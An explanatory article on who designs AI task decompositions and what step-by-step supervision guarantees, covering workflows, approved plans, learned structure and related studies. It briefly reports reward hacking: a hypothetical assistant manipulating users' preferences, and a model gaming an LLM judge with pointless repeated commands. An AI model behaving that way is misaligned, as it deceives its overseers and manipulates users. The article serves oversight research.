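# Who writes the task decomposition: engineers' workflows, approved model plans and learned structure

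## Where can a task decomposition come from?

A task decomposition is the division of a task into subtasks, together with their order and what passes from one to the next. Recipes and house-building schedules are examples. In artificial intelligence, the term mostly applies to systems built on large language models, the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when a job is too long for a single answer. A system that reviews medical studies may call a model hundreds of times, and it needs a decomposition to specify what each call should do.

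A task decomposition can come from three sources. Engineers can write it into a program before any task arrives. A model can write one for the task at hand, which a person or a second model acting as overseer approves before work starts. It can also emerge without anyone writing it, when training or an automatic search favors ways of dividing the work that lead to success at the task. The source matters for safety because it determines what a supervisor has to inspect. A supervisor can review an engineer's program long before it runs, but a decomposition learned in training may exist only in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

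### Feedback on steps and feedback on results

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research group Ought. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum. Process-based systems, at one end, rely on task decompositions that people can understand and on process supervision, which is direct feedback on the reasoning steps. Outcome-based systems, at the other end, are optimised end to end using outcome supervision, which is feedback on the final result alone.

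Ought's example from the outcome end is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data. One of its three networks looks like a model of the world, but training tunes all three jointly for reward, so this "world model" need not contain anything a person would recognise as a description of the game. Parts with sensible names therefore don't prove that a decomposition is meaningful. The example from the other end is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan.

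Most systems fall somewhere in between. A process-based question-answering system might train one network to turn questions into search queries, another to pull extracts from the results and a third to summarise them, each using human demonstrations or feedback. Ought places WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, in the middle because it learned its search strategies from ratings of the final answers. Developers can change how one stage is supervised without changing the stages themselves.

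*The Critical Horizon* (2026) formally defines outcome supervision and process supervision. Let τ be the full record of one attempt at a task and R its final result. Under outcome supervision, the learner receives pairs (τ, R), which include every intermediate state but no label marking any step as correct or incorrect. Process supervision adds a label for each step. Partial supervision lies between the two, with a label every k steps. It comes close to full process supervision when k = 1, and only the outcome remains once k reaches the length of the attempt. Under outcome supervision, a person may therefore be able to read every step a system takes, even though the system never received feedback on any of them.

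*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress* (2026) traces the comparison between feedback on steps and feedback on outcomes to Uesato and colleagues (2022). It credits Lightman and colleagues (2023) with showing that process supervision, which gives feedback on individual steps, outperformed outcome supervision on mathematical reasoning. The choice matters more on long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that when a single reward at the end has to account for dozens of actions, spreading it evenly gives credit or blame to steps that did not deserve it.

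Ought had other reasons for preferring process to outcomes. For forecasts over decades, or for policy, outcome data arrive too late or cost too much. A system that optimises a measured outcome may also learn to get a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it, which researchers call reward hacking. Stuhlmüller and Byun still expected steady pressure towards outcome-based training, since end-to-end training can almost always improve any single metric. Whether checking steps makes a system safer depends on what the steps are and how they combine.

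Neither kind of supervision determines who writes the steps. Ought notes that a task can be broken into subtasks by the designer or "for better scalability on-the-fly by the system itself", since decomposing a task is another subtask.

### One literature review, built three ways

Ought's post has an example that shows the difference well. Someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them, and starts on the research literature with a procedure like this:

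1. Clarify the question: what kind of iron, which benefits, and how the answer will decide the matter.
2. Search for candidate papers.
3. For each paper, check that it addresses the question in a similar population, that it is a randomised controlled trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and that its risk of bias is acceptably low.
4. Discard every paper that fails a check.
5. If any papers remain, synthesise them into an answer.
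6. If none remain, relax the question and return to step 2.

Stuhlmüller and Byun themselves call this process far from great, but a reader can at least tell what each step is for.

An engineer can turn the list into a workflow, a decomposition fixed in program code before the task arrives, with models filling in the steps. The program loops over the papers and calls a model to judge, say, whether a paper reports a randomised trial. Ordinary code handles steps 4 and 6. The model can misjudge a paper, but it cannot skip the check. If the code never passes discarded papers to the synthesis step, the model cannot use them there. Elicit, a research assistant that began at Ought, sells a similar workflow. Its systematic reviews gather papers, screen them, extract data and write a report, in that order. Users can switch the screening stages off, but they cannot run full-text screening without screening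 abstracts first. Models still write some of the content used in the stages, such as the screening criteria, which Elicit generates from the research question and the user can edit.

A fixed sequence fits only one kind of job, which is why Elicit (2025) says it added a Research Agent. The agent turns each request into its own program and executes it, and is meant for work such as comparing products across regulatory filings and press releases.

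In the second version of the iron review, a model writes a plan, which is a decomposition for this one task. The plan might repeat the six steps, or it might put a question about the person's last blood test before any searching. The person reads the plan, changes it if necessary and approves it. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* works this way when a developer turns on "collaborative planning". The first request returns a proposed research plan instead of a report. The plan can be revised in further messages, and research begins only after a message that switches planning mode off.

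In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a more explicit version. A plan is a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. The system starts work only after the user presses "Accept" or types the word. If it replans midway, the user must approve the new plan. The researchers chose plain-language steps over a Python program, which could have expressed any structure but would have been harder for users to read.

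For the third version, developers collect many questions like the one about iron, let a model search and write answers, and have people rate the answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. Nobody supplies the six steps. The model learns to look for randomised trials if doing so tends to produce better-rated answers, but it may never learn this if raters seldom notice when it doesn't look. A decomposition that training or search produces in this way is learned structure. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced a product of roughly this kind. The company trained the model with end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, and it learned to plan and carry out multi-step searches, backtracking where necessary. A sidebar summarised the steps as the model took them.

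### Workflows and agents

The best-known way of sorting such systems comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, published by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang in December 2024. *Building effective agents* divides them into workflows, in which predefined code paths orchestrate models and tools, and agents, in which models direct their own processes and tool use. Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps. They warn that agents cost more and can compound their own errors.

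This distinction separates the engineer's iron review from the other two cases but doesn't separate those two from each other. A model that follows its own approved plan is directing its own process, and so is a model that learned its search habits from ratings, so both count as agents. The definition concerns control while the system runs, whereas an approved plan and learned structure differ earlier, in how the structure arose and what grounds anyone had for using it.

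The categories can also overlap, because a workflow can contain a plan made by a model. Anthropic's list of workflows includes orchestrator-workers, in which a central model, the orchestrator, breaks down the task and hands the parts to other models. The engineer decides in advance that the task will be divided, but the orchestrator chooses the subtasks based on the input. For example, a change to a program may involve four files or forty.

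### Five questions that place a system

Sorting task decompositions more finely requires asking who proposes the structure, what selects it, when it becomes final, whether a person can read it, and whether anything enforces it.

The first two are easy to confuse, since an engineer who writes a workflow usually also decides to use it. *CB-Orchestrator* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) separates them. It keeps a pool of workflows and learns from measured answer quality which one to run for each question. The pool can hold workflows designed by people or discovered by an automatic search. The experiments used workflows found by search, and the system averaged 81.37% on four mathematics and coding benchmarks, against 78.76% for AFlow, which settles on one workflow per type of task. With this design, an engineer could write the iron review by hand, and the system could still use measured results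 to decide whether to run it. Conversely, a model can write a plan that a person selects purely by judgement, before there are any results.

*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) sorts the literature by whether structure is settled before deployment, just before a particular run, or during the run. It also distinguishes four degrees of change at run time: the system may change nothing, choose among existing parts, generate a new structure, or edit one that is already running. Timing limits what approval can cover, because nobody can approve a division of the task in advance if the system makes it halfway through the run.

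Whether a person can read the structure depends partly on which object they are looking at. Yue and colleagues distinguish the reusable template, the structure a particular run uses, and the execution trace, which records what happened. Elicit's template includes optional full-text screening, a run with that stage switched off has a shorter structure, and the trace would hold the searches and verdicts. Someone who reads only the template knows what could happen to the iron question, while the trace comes after the run, too late to prevent anything.

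Some task decompositions are enforced more strictly than others. Code that never passes on a discarded paper enforces step 4 completely. A plan written in prose is enforced only as far as the model follows it, though surrounding code can help. In Magentic-UI, for example, a program tracks the current step, while a model judges whether that step is complete.

The three versions of the iron review come out as follows.

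| | Engineer's workflow | Approved plan | Structure learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes it? | Engineers | A model, for this question | The model, by trying things during training |
| What selects it? | Usually the engineers' judgement, sometimes test scores | Approval by a person or an overseer model | Ratings of final answers |
| When does it become final? | Before the question arrives | Before work starts, barring a new plan midway | During the work |
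| Can a person read it? | Yes, as code | Yes, as text | Only as a record of steps |
| Does anything enforce it? | The program | The executor's compliance and any code around it | Nothing outside the model |

The last column describes only training. Automatic search can also produce learned structure, and that structure may be legible. For example, the workflows in Sun and colleagues' pool are Python programs.

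### Mixed cases

Real products often fit more than one column. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a feature called dynamic workflows, in which Claude writes a JavaScript program that launches and coordinates many subagents, each a model with a narrower task. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), by Thariq Shihipar and Sid Bidasaria, explains why this is useful. A model that works through a long job in a single session may lose track of constraints as it summarises its own history. It may also stop early, for instance after 35 of the 50 items in a security review, whereas a loop in code can go through all 50.

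Despite its name, such a script starts as a plan that a model proposes and a person approves. According to Anthropic's documentation, the command-line version can show the user the planned phases before a run, and the user can open the script, comment on it, approve it or cancel. In the tool's automatic mode, a classifier can approve it instead. The script is enforced like an engineer's workflow, because a separate program executes it line by line, although each subagent still decides how to do its own part.

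The user can then save the script as a command. From that point it is fixed in code before the next task arrives, which makes it a workflow in the strict sense, although no engineer wrote it. Anthropic suggests saving a script once a run has done what the user wanted, so a script saved on this advice has been selected by an observed result, perhaps only one, as well as by the user's approval. Later runs may not require approval. When the user runs a saved or bundled workflow by name, Claude Code offers to stop asking about it in that project, but it never offers this for a script that Claude has just written for the current task. Someone who saved a script that did well on iron could therefore run it on vitamin D without looking at it again, having read it only as a plan for iron. Users also don't have to enforce the saved script, since Shihipar and Bidasaria suggest that those who want flexibility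 tell Claude to treat a shared workflow as a template and not run it verbatim.

ChatGPT's deep research also combines learned structure with an approved plan, but it started with learned structure when OpenAI launched it in 2025, and the approval step came later. OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, describes a proposed research plan that the user can review and modify before the work begins. The user can also interrupt the research at any time. The plan the user approves is a short text. If one line of the iron plan reads "assess the quality of the trials", the user has agreed to that step, but the model still has to break it down further. How many papers it opens, what it looks for in them and when it stops all depend on its training.

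## What can checking each step guarantee?

A user who approves the line "assess the quality of the trials", and afterwards reads how the model went about it, has checked something, but it takes some care to say what. A guarantee is a property that must hold if stated assumptions hold. A long run of good results is weaker, because it shows only that the property has held so far. Checking the steps of a task can contribute to four different guarantees:

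- Permitted execution: the steps run only in the allowed order and with the allowed tools.
- Step correctness: each step does what it is supposed to do.
- Sound composition: steps that are each correct add up to a whole that is correct and harmless.
- No multi-step incentive: training does not reward strategies spread over several steps.

Permitted execution is the easiest guarantee to get, since nobody has to judge the quality of the work. The engineer's version of the iron review already provides it for the screening step. The guarantee depends on a decomposition that code can enforce and a tool list that limits what each step can do. Without such limits, a step that can run any command could also do most of the other steps' work.

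A checker can judge whether a step is correct only if there is a standard it can apply to that step without knowing how the whole task turns out. "Is this a randomised trial?" has such a standard, but "Is this a promising search term?" barely does. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with language feedback, notes that supervising steps is costly, and hard even to define when it is unclear what makes an intermediate step correct.

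Whether correct steps produce a correct result depends on how the task was divided. Suppose the iron review has no step for requesting a blood test. Every search, screening verdict and summary could be right, and the review might still recommend supplements to someone who already has too much iron. Checking the steps one by one would not reveal that one is missing.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) translates workflows into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its structural check looks for steps that the program can never reach or that read a variable no earlier step has produced, and it needs no assumption about the model. Its semantic check gives each step preconditions and postconditions and proves that earlier steps establish whatever a later one requires. Unlike the structural check, this proof depends on an explicit assumption that a model that starts a step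 with its preconditions satisfied can finish it with its postconditions satisfied. A further check uses the record of a run to test whether that assumption held.

Workflows that passed the semantic check outperformed those that failed it by an average of 11.94% across five models and two kinds of task. Some that passed still produced wrong answers, and the same paper includes a method for repairing them. The proof covers only the written conditions, which in this case a language model wrote from the step instructions. A workflow that omits a blood test can therefore pass if no condition mentions the test.

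The guarantee about incentives concerns training, so inspecting a single run cannot establish it. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) imagine an assistant that training rewards for its users' total satisfaction. The assistant could earn more reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences cannot raise the rating of the action that caused it. The assistant may still influence their preferences, but training no longer gives it an incentive to do so.

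For step-by-step checking to work, the credit for a step must not depend on anything that happens after it. The training method MONA is designed to meet this condition. Feedback on every step is not enough, because a learning algorithm that adds up the ratings over a whole task will reinforce an early step that makes high ratings easier to get later. The steps also have to be short, because a model could carry out a whole strategy within a single step that covers a week of unsupervised work.

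### A worked example

Suppose a task has n steps and the executor, meaning the model or program that carries them out, gets each one wrong with probability e. A checker catches a share c of the errors, and the executor then fixes them. An uncorrected error remains in any given step with probability e(1 − c). Let d be the probability that the decomposition itself is wrong, so that even perfect steps would give a bad result. The task succeeds only if the decomposition is right and no step error gets through:

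P(failure) = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With ten steps and a 5% error rate per step, the chance of failure comes out as follows.

| | Decomposition certainly right (d = 0) | 10% chance it is wrong (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| No checking (c = 0) | 40.1% | 46.1% |
| Checker catches 80% of errors (c = 0.8) | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Checker catches every error (c = 1) | 0% | 10% |

Checking each step is worth doing because it cuts failures from 40.1% to 9.6% when the decomposition is sound. But if d, the chance that the decomposition is unsound, is 0.1, even perfect checking leaves a 10% failure rate. With the imperfect checker, the overall failure rate is 18.6%. Halving d lowers it to 14.1%, and halving the errors that the checker misses lowers it to 14.4%, so in this example a supervisor should care about the two almost equally. Step errors matter more on longer tasks. At the same error and checking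 rates, a 100-step task would fail 63.4% of the time from step errors alone.

### When errors are not independent

The formula makes several assumptions, any of which can be false: errors occur independently at each step and at a constant rate, the checker is equally good at every step, repairs introduce no new mistakes, and one missed error ruins the result.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts with the same simplification. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ, and its success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong therefore has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that gets 0.1% wrong has the same chance of completing about 693.

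They then tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, named one word per turn and asked for a running total, so the models had no planning to do. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of those in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the worse a model did at turn 100, and larger models were no less vulnerable. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason before answering, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. For models that are affected, correcting a mistake early helps more than the formula implies, because it also makes later mistakes less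 likely.

Dependence between steps can also make the formula too pessimistic. If a 1% per-step error rate comes entirely from 1% of runs in which every step goes wrong, only 1% of ten-step runs fail, instead of the 9.6% the formula gives. Dependence between the executor and the checker is more worrying, because a checker built on the same model, or reading the same misleading abstract, may miss exactly the errors the executor tends to make. A catch rate of 80% on planted mistakes is then a poor guide to c in real use.

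The most impressive demonstration of checking at scale had to deal with correlated errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They assigned every move to a separate model call and sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of any other. If a call is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

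1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At an error rate of one in 1,000 and a lead of three votes, this puts the chance of any mistake in the million-move task at about 0.1%. The system ran on the small model GPT-4.1-mini and made no mistakes.

Voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one and the votes are reasonably independent. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. They expected at most one or two such moves if the votes were independent, but found many more when their software tried to repair badly formatted answers. Discarding malformed and overlong answers reduced the number, though one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

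In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through a chain of 196 dependent steps. This is another counterexample to the view that compounding errors must make long tasks fail. The MD5 and Hanoi tasks both have a known algorithm, and in the Hanoi experiment the researchers also put the strategy into every prompt, which sets d to zero by design. The results show how far checking can reduce e(1 − c), but they do not show how often anyone would have found the right steps unaided.

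### The mathematics experiments

Most of the early evidence for supervising steps comes from school mathematics. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a 70-billion-parameter model that wrote its solutions line by line. Some of their training methods used only whether the final answer was right, while others used people's worked solutions or their judgments of individual steps. For these judgments, annotators marked the first step with a major mistake in a solution written by the model. Earlier steps counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. After cleaning, the researchers had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, which they used to train a process reward model that scores new steps automatically.

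The kind of feedback had little effect on the final answers but more on the reasoning. Without a reward model, training on final answers left 23.5% of answers wrong, and training on human solutions left 22.3% wrong. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 19.8% contained at least one bad step after training on final answers, compared with 11.4% after training on human solutions. For example, one solution reasoned that "there are 2 days in a day" and still correctly found that a man uses 12 face masks every two days.

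Surprisingly, a reward model that learned only from final answers agreed with human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the outcome labels it had trained on (77%). Reinforcement learning against this model, starting from imitation, gave 12.7% wrong answers and 3.4% flawed reasoning. The equivalent with human step labels gave 12.9% and 3.8%, so the extra labels made no measurable difference there. The reasoning figures are noisy, though, because the 3.4% could be anything from 0 to 6.8%, depending on whether one rater or both had to object. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They also warn that mathematics may be a special case, since bad steps seldom lead to good results there but may do so elsewhere, as when manipulation raises user satisfaction.

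Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used the harder MATH dataset and collected 800,000 step labels, about 80 times as many as DeepMind. They generated many solutions to each problem and selected the one each reward model ranked highest. The process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems, more than the outcome-supervised model, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) calls this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the method with safety advantages also performed better, but says it is unknown how far the result extends beyond mathematics. The harder problems and larger set of labels may explain why step labels improved the answers here but hardly did at DeepMind, though the two studies' designs differ too much to be sure.

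In both studies the model wrote the steps, and people or a reward model graded them. Nobody laid out the steps in advance or approved a plan before the model began. The experiments supervised individual steps and not the overall structure, with one small exception. Uesato's annotators also had to mark a step as a major mistake if no correct solution could be reached without undoing it, so a hopeless approach could lose marks. Neither study compared different ways of dividing a problem, so the experiments support claims about step correctness but offer little evidence about decomposition.

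### Step rewards since 2025

Later work has qualified the case for step feedback. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Jia, Rakhlin and Xie compare how much data each kind of supervision needs in theory. As *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises their result, both kinds need the same amount of data when learning from a fixed set of past attempts, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. This holds only if the past attempts cover the situations that the candidate policies would get into. The polynomial factor can still be large. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports that step labels reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for chains of 20 steps, and gives a factor of 21.7 for 100 steps. The advantage disappears when all the candidate systems produce the same distribution of intermediate steps.

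Step labels may not have to come from people either. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to read a solution, reason about it, label each step and then predict whether the final answer was right. Training rewarded only the prediction, but the step labels also improved, because careful checking leads to better predictions. A 4-billion-parameter model did well at finding faulty steps after training on just 3,200 solutions, none with step labels. This fits DeepMind's odd result and weakens the argument that good step checking needs hundreds of thousands of human labels, at least in mathematics.

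*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step rewards can also make training unstable and reasoning needlessly long. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that an outcome reward is hard to game if the program that checks the answer is trustworthy, whereas a process reward model is itself trained and has biases that the model learning from it can exploit.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this on programming tasks. The model writes a plan and then executes it. It receives a reward for solving the task, a smaller one for each stage whose goals it meets, and a penalty for pointless tool calls. This combination worked better than training on outcomes alone. But a language model judges some of the stage goals, and when the researchers removed the penalties, the model being trained began to satisfy the judge with pointless actions, such as running the same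 command repeatedly. Repeated commands rose 66.8% above the untrained model's level, and the model solved 49.4% of problems, compared with 56.0% with the penalties.

The model was rewarded for writing the plan only through the outcome, so measured results selected the decomposition, while step feedback shaped how the model carried it out. Because final success also rewards the earlier steps, this training gives no guarantee against multi-step strategies. One of Uesato's methods came much closer because it treated every step as a separate episode and kept the best-scoring of 96 candidates before moving on. Both approaches count as process supervision, so the label alone doesn't settle which incentives a model has.

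### Problems that may not divide

So far we have assumed that someone could reduce d with enough care. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued that for many problems people cannot find a good division. He was criticizing proposals in which a person, or a model imitating one, splits a question among helpers who each have little time and may split their parts further. His main evidence is ordinary companies, where most people mean well but projects still suffer because coordination and clear interfaces between parts are scarce. He expects that a business owner and a lawyer working together will usually write a worse contract than an owner who knows contract law.

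Ought had tried something close to this by giving people programming puzzles to solve in relay, with each person working for a few minutes and leaving notes for the next. According to a participant whose account Wentworth passes on, people spent their turns catching up and repeating one another's work until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in one turn. An engineer who joined the discussion said teams do better when their members' knowledge overlaps. For example, the best answer to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, which a person who sees only the laser part will never suggest.

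If that is right, d is close to 1 for such problems, no matter how reliable the steps are. The laser step may not even have its own standard of correctness, because whether a laser is good enough depends on the algorithm.

Defenders replied that teams regularly achieve more than individuals, often because different people work on different parts. One critic of the approach agreed that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, but objected that a general method for supervising AI needs almost every subproblem to be divisible, and that a single indivisible one can spoil the rest. This requirement is harder to meet when a task is split repeatedly. If a task involves ten nested splits, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, then d, the chance that at least one is wrong, is already 9.6%.

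A better reply is that copies of a model have less reason than employees to engage in office politics, and that developers can work out an elaborate protocol once and use it for every copy, while a company has to train each new person. Wentworth accepts the point about protocols, though he thinks proposals that rely on it should test it. He finds the point about politics less convincing, because a persuasive but false message can spread up a hierarchy even when everyone in it is honest. People also disagreed about what the relay showed. One defender had predicted that it would go badly with such short turns, and would have been more hopeful about half-hour turns.

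The Hanoi result supports the reply about protocols, since a million narrow calls worked together without a mistake. It does not answer Wentworth's argument, because the puzzle came already divided, and Meyerson and colleagues say that how to discover good decompositions automatically is an open question. With more capable models, another option is to divide the work less. A model that can work on the laser and the algorithm together needs no interface between them, but its checker then has to judge the whole design in one step.

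## What does a workflow written by engineers guarantee?

A workflow in program code guarantees that the system executes only what the code permits, as in the screening step of the iron review. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the model in such a system a module whose decisions stay within its own step. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model works freely within each step but cannot skip one or add a fourth.

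Someone who reads this program knows every step that can occur, including steps in branches that rarely run. Engineers can put a check after the necessity review and be certain that every request reaches it. They can also test the review on its own by running it on old cases with known answers, since it always receives the same kind of input and returns the same kind of output. An agent that chooses its own steps may have no separate review to test.

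The code does not determine what the model writes within a step. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes an invoice workflow with unusually thorough checks. Software turns an uploaded invoice into text, and a model extracts the vendor and the amounts. Ordinary code then repairs badly formatted output, sets duplicates aside and compares the invoice with a database, and a person reviews ambiguous cases. But if the model reads $1,800 as $1,300, the output is still well formed and may pass every automatic check, because none of them compares the amount with the original invoice.

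The workflow's author may also not have foreseen an input. Suppose the iron review asks whether each paper reports a randomised trial, and one paper reports two trials, only one of them randomised. Neither "yes" nor "no" is right, and the program has no other option. Engineers at Ought had this problem with real papers. Their test set of 47 papers contained 61 experiments, so they had to judge trials rather than papers. An agent might detect the problem and change its procedure, but a fixed program keeps following the same steps until someone edits it.

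### Finding the component that fails

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), written by Ought's engineers, describes in detail how to improve a workflow of this kind. They worked on questions that users of Elicit ask about scientific papers. The results are more dated than the method, because most of the decompositions helped by getting round a limit of the main model. That model, text-davinci-002, could handle only 4,096 tokens of prompt and answer together, or roughly 3,000 words.

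The developers start with the simplest decomposition that could work and test it on inputs with reference answers. When the final answer is wrong, they check a record of every model call for the first step that went wrong. They split that step into smaller ones, reword its prompt or give it more context, and run the tests again. Ought built a program called ICE to display these records because a single run could involve thousands of calls.

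One task was to say whether a randomised trial used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. The first version ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and had the model answer from the top one. It misclassified 14 trials, all of which had used a placebo, and each time the ranking step had missed the clearest passage about it. The developers replaced this version with two lines of reasoning and had the program combine the answers. In one, the model identified the trial's arms, the groups that receive different treatments, and checked whether any looked like a placebo group. In the other, the model judged every paragraph separately and the program pooled the verdicts.

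Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, but the records showed that almost all the gain came from the paragraphs rather than the other line, which the developers had modelled on their own way of reading papers. Whenever that line found a placebo arm, it also concluded that participants might have known which arm they were in, so it answered "unclear". A reviewer who read the workflow without its records would probably have approved of that step. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" also scored 94%, but only 10% on the descriptions.

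| Task | Cases | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the arms of each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Report how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

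The test sets were small. The gain on placebo descriptions, for example, is a rise from 5 correct answers to 13.

Separate steps also let developers test one step by supplying its correct input by hand, which would be hard to do with an agent. On the question of how well participants kept to the treatment, 51 of the first version's 64 errors were false claims that a paper did not mention the matter, and all of them came from the step that selected paragraphs. When the developers supplied the right paragraphs, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%. Better selection could therefore raise accuracy by up to 24 points, and the remaining 23% of answers would still be wrong because of the answering step. The final version reduced the false "not mentioned" answers to 18, but the number of answers to questions that a paper did not address rose from 6 to 12.

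The last row of the table shows the result of a transfer test. The developers took the decomposition that had worked best on the medical trials and applied it to papers on language processing, with new worked examples in the prompt. It performed best there too, which is modest evidence that a good decomposition can work on tasks other than the one it was made for.

All of this depended on reference answers that people had to write. Two paid annotators answered each question separately, and a trusted Ought worker then produced the final version, usually after substantial changes. The developers kept correcting these answers as they found mistakes. Elicit offered about 20 preset questions at the time and also let users type their own. A question that a user has just typed has no reference answer to test against.

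Engineers proposed every version of these workflows, but chose which ones to keep largely by their accuracy on the reference answers. Reppert and colleagues expected models to eventually take over the diagnosis and rewriting.

### A fixed pipeline against agents

The best-known comparison between workflows and agents comes from software repair. The usual benchmark, SWE-bench, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. A system has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. By 2024, most research systems for this task were agents that searched files, edited code and ran commands in whatever order they chose. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether the task needed an agent.

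Their pipeline has three stages, and the model never decides what to do next. First, the model locates the fault by narrowing the project down to suspicious files, then to classes and functions, then to places to edit. Second, it writes 40 candidate patches. Third, the program runs the project's existing tests and a new test, written by the model to reproduce the reported problem, and then chooses the most common of the remaining patches.

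Agentless solved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. It solved more than any open-source agent at the time, though some commercial systems did better, the best reaching 43%. SWE-agent, an open-source agent, solved 18.3% with the same model, GPT-4o, at an average cost of $2.53. Xia and colleagues also objected that agents are hard to oversee, since an agent may take 30 or 40 turns on one problem, and it is hard to find the turn where it went wrong.

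In the pipeline, by contrast, they could measure how often each stage discarded the correct code or patch. The correct files were among the candidates after the first narrowing for 81.7% of problems, but the correct classes and functions remained after the second for only 58.3%. A correct patch was among the 40 candidates for 126 problems, but the selection stage chose an incorrect one for 30 of them.

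The same measurements show that a check at a known point may still be unreliable. The model wrote a test that appeared to reproduce the fault for 213 problems, but when the researchers applied the developers' own correct fix, only 94 of those tests showed the fault as fixed. The tests still raised the number of solved problems from 81 to 96. But someone who knew only that every patch goes through a reproduction test would overestimate the quality of the patches.

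Commercial agents did better than Agentless on bug reports that gave no clue to the fault's location, where open-ended searching helps. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) adds that fixed pipelines struggle when a problem needs several rounds of incremental changes. In both cases, the right next step depends on the result of the previous one.

Within a year the ranking had reversed. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) collects every entry on two public leaderboards up to July 2025. The newer one, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 human-checked problems.

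| | Agentless | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, both with GPT-4o (2024) | 32.0% | 18.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, both with GPT-4o (2024) | 38.8% | 23.2% |
| SWE-bench Lite, best entry by July 2025 | 40.7% | 56.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, best entry by July 2025 | 50.8% | 66% |

Only the 2024 rows compare the designs on the same model. SWE-agent's later score on Lite used Claude 4 Sonnet, a much stronger model than GPT-4o, so some of the gap may reflect the model rather than the design. Agents probably gain more than pipelines when models improve, because a better model also makes better decisions about what to do next. Martinez and Franch found that no single architecture consistently performed best. Many entries were hybrids, in which people defined the stages and the permitted moves between them, and the model chose its path within those limits.

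*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* still cites Agentless as showing that a fixed pipeline beats dynamic planning at fixing bugs. That finding was about 2024 models, so it is a weak reason to choose a pipeline today. *SWE-AGILE* (2026) still lists pipelines and agents as the two main approaches to software repair. But Wang and colleagues observe in *Lean4AgenticRL* (October 2026) that most modern agent harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, have no fixed workflow.

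Pipelines are also used to train models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a simplified Agentless to focus reinforcement learning on writing the patch. *Kimi-Dev* first trains a model on the pipeline's separate stages, which makes its later training as an agent more stable and efficient. An agent may therefore have learned its skills from a decomposition that engineers wrote, yet not be required to follow it afterwards.

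### What a proof about a workflow covers

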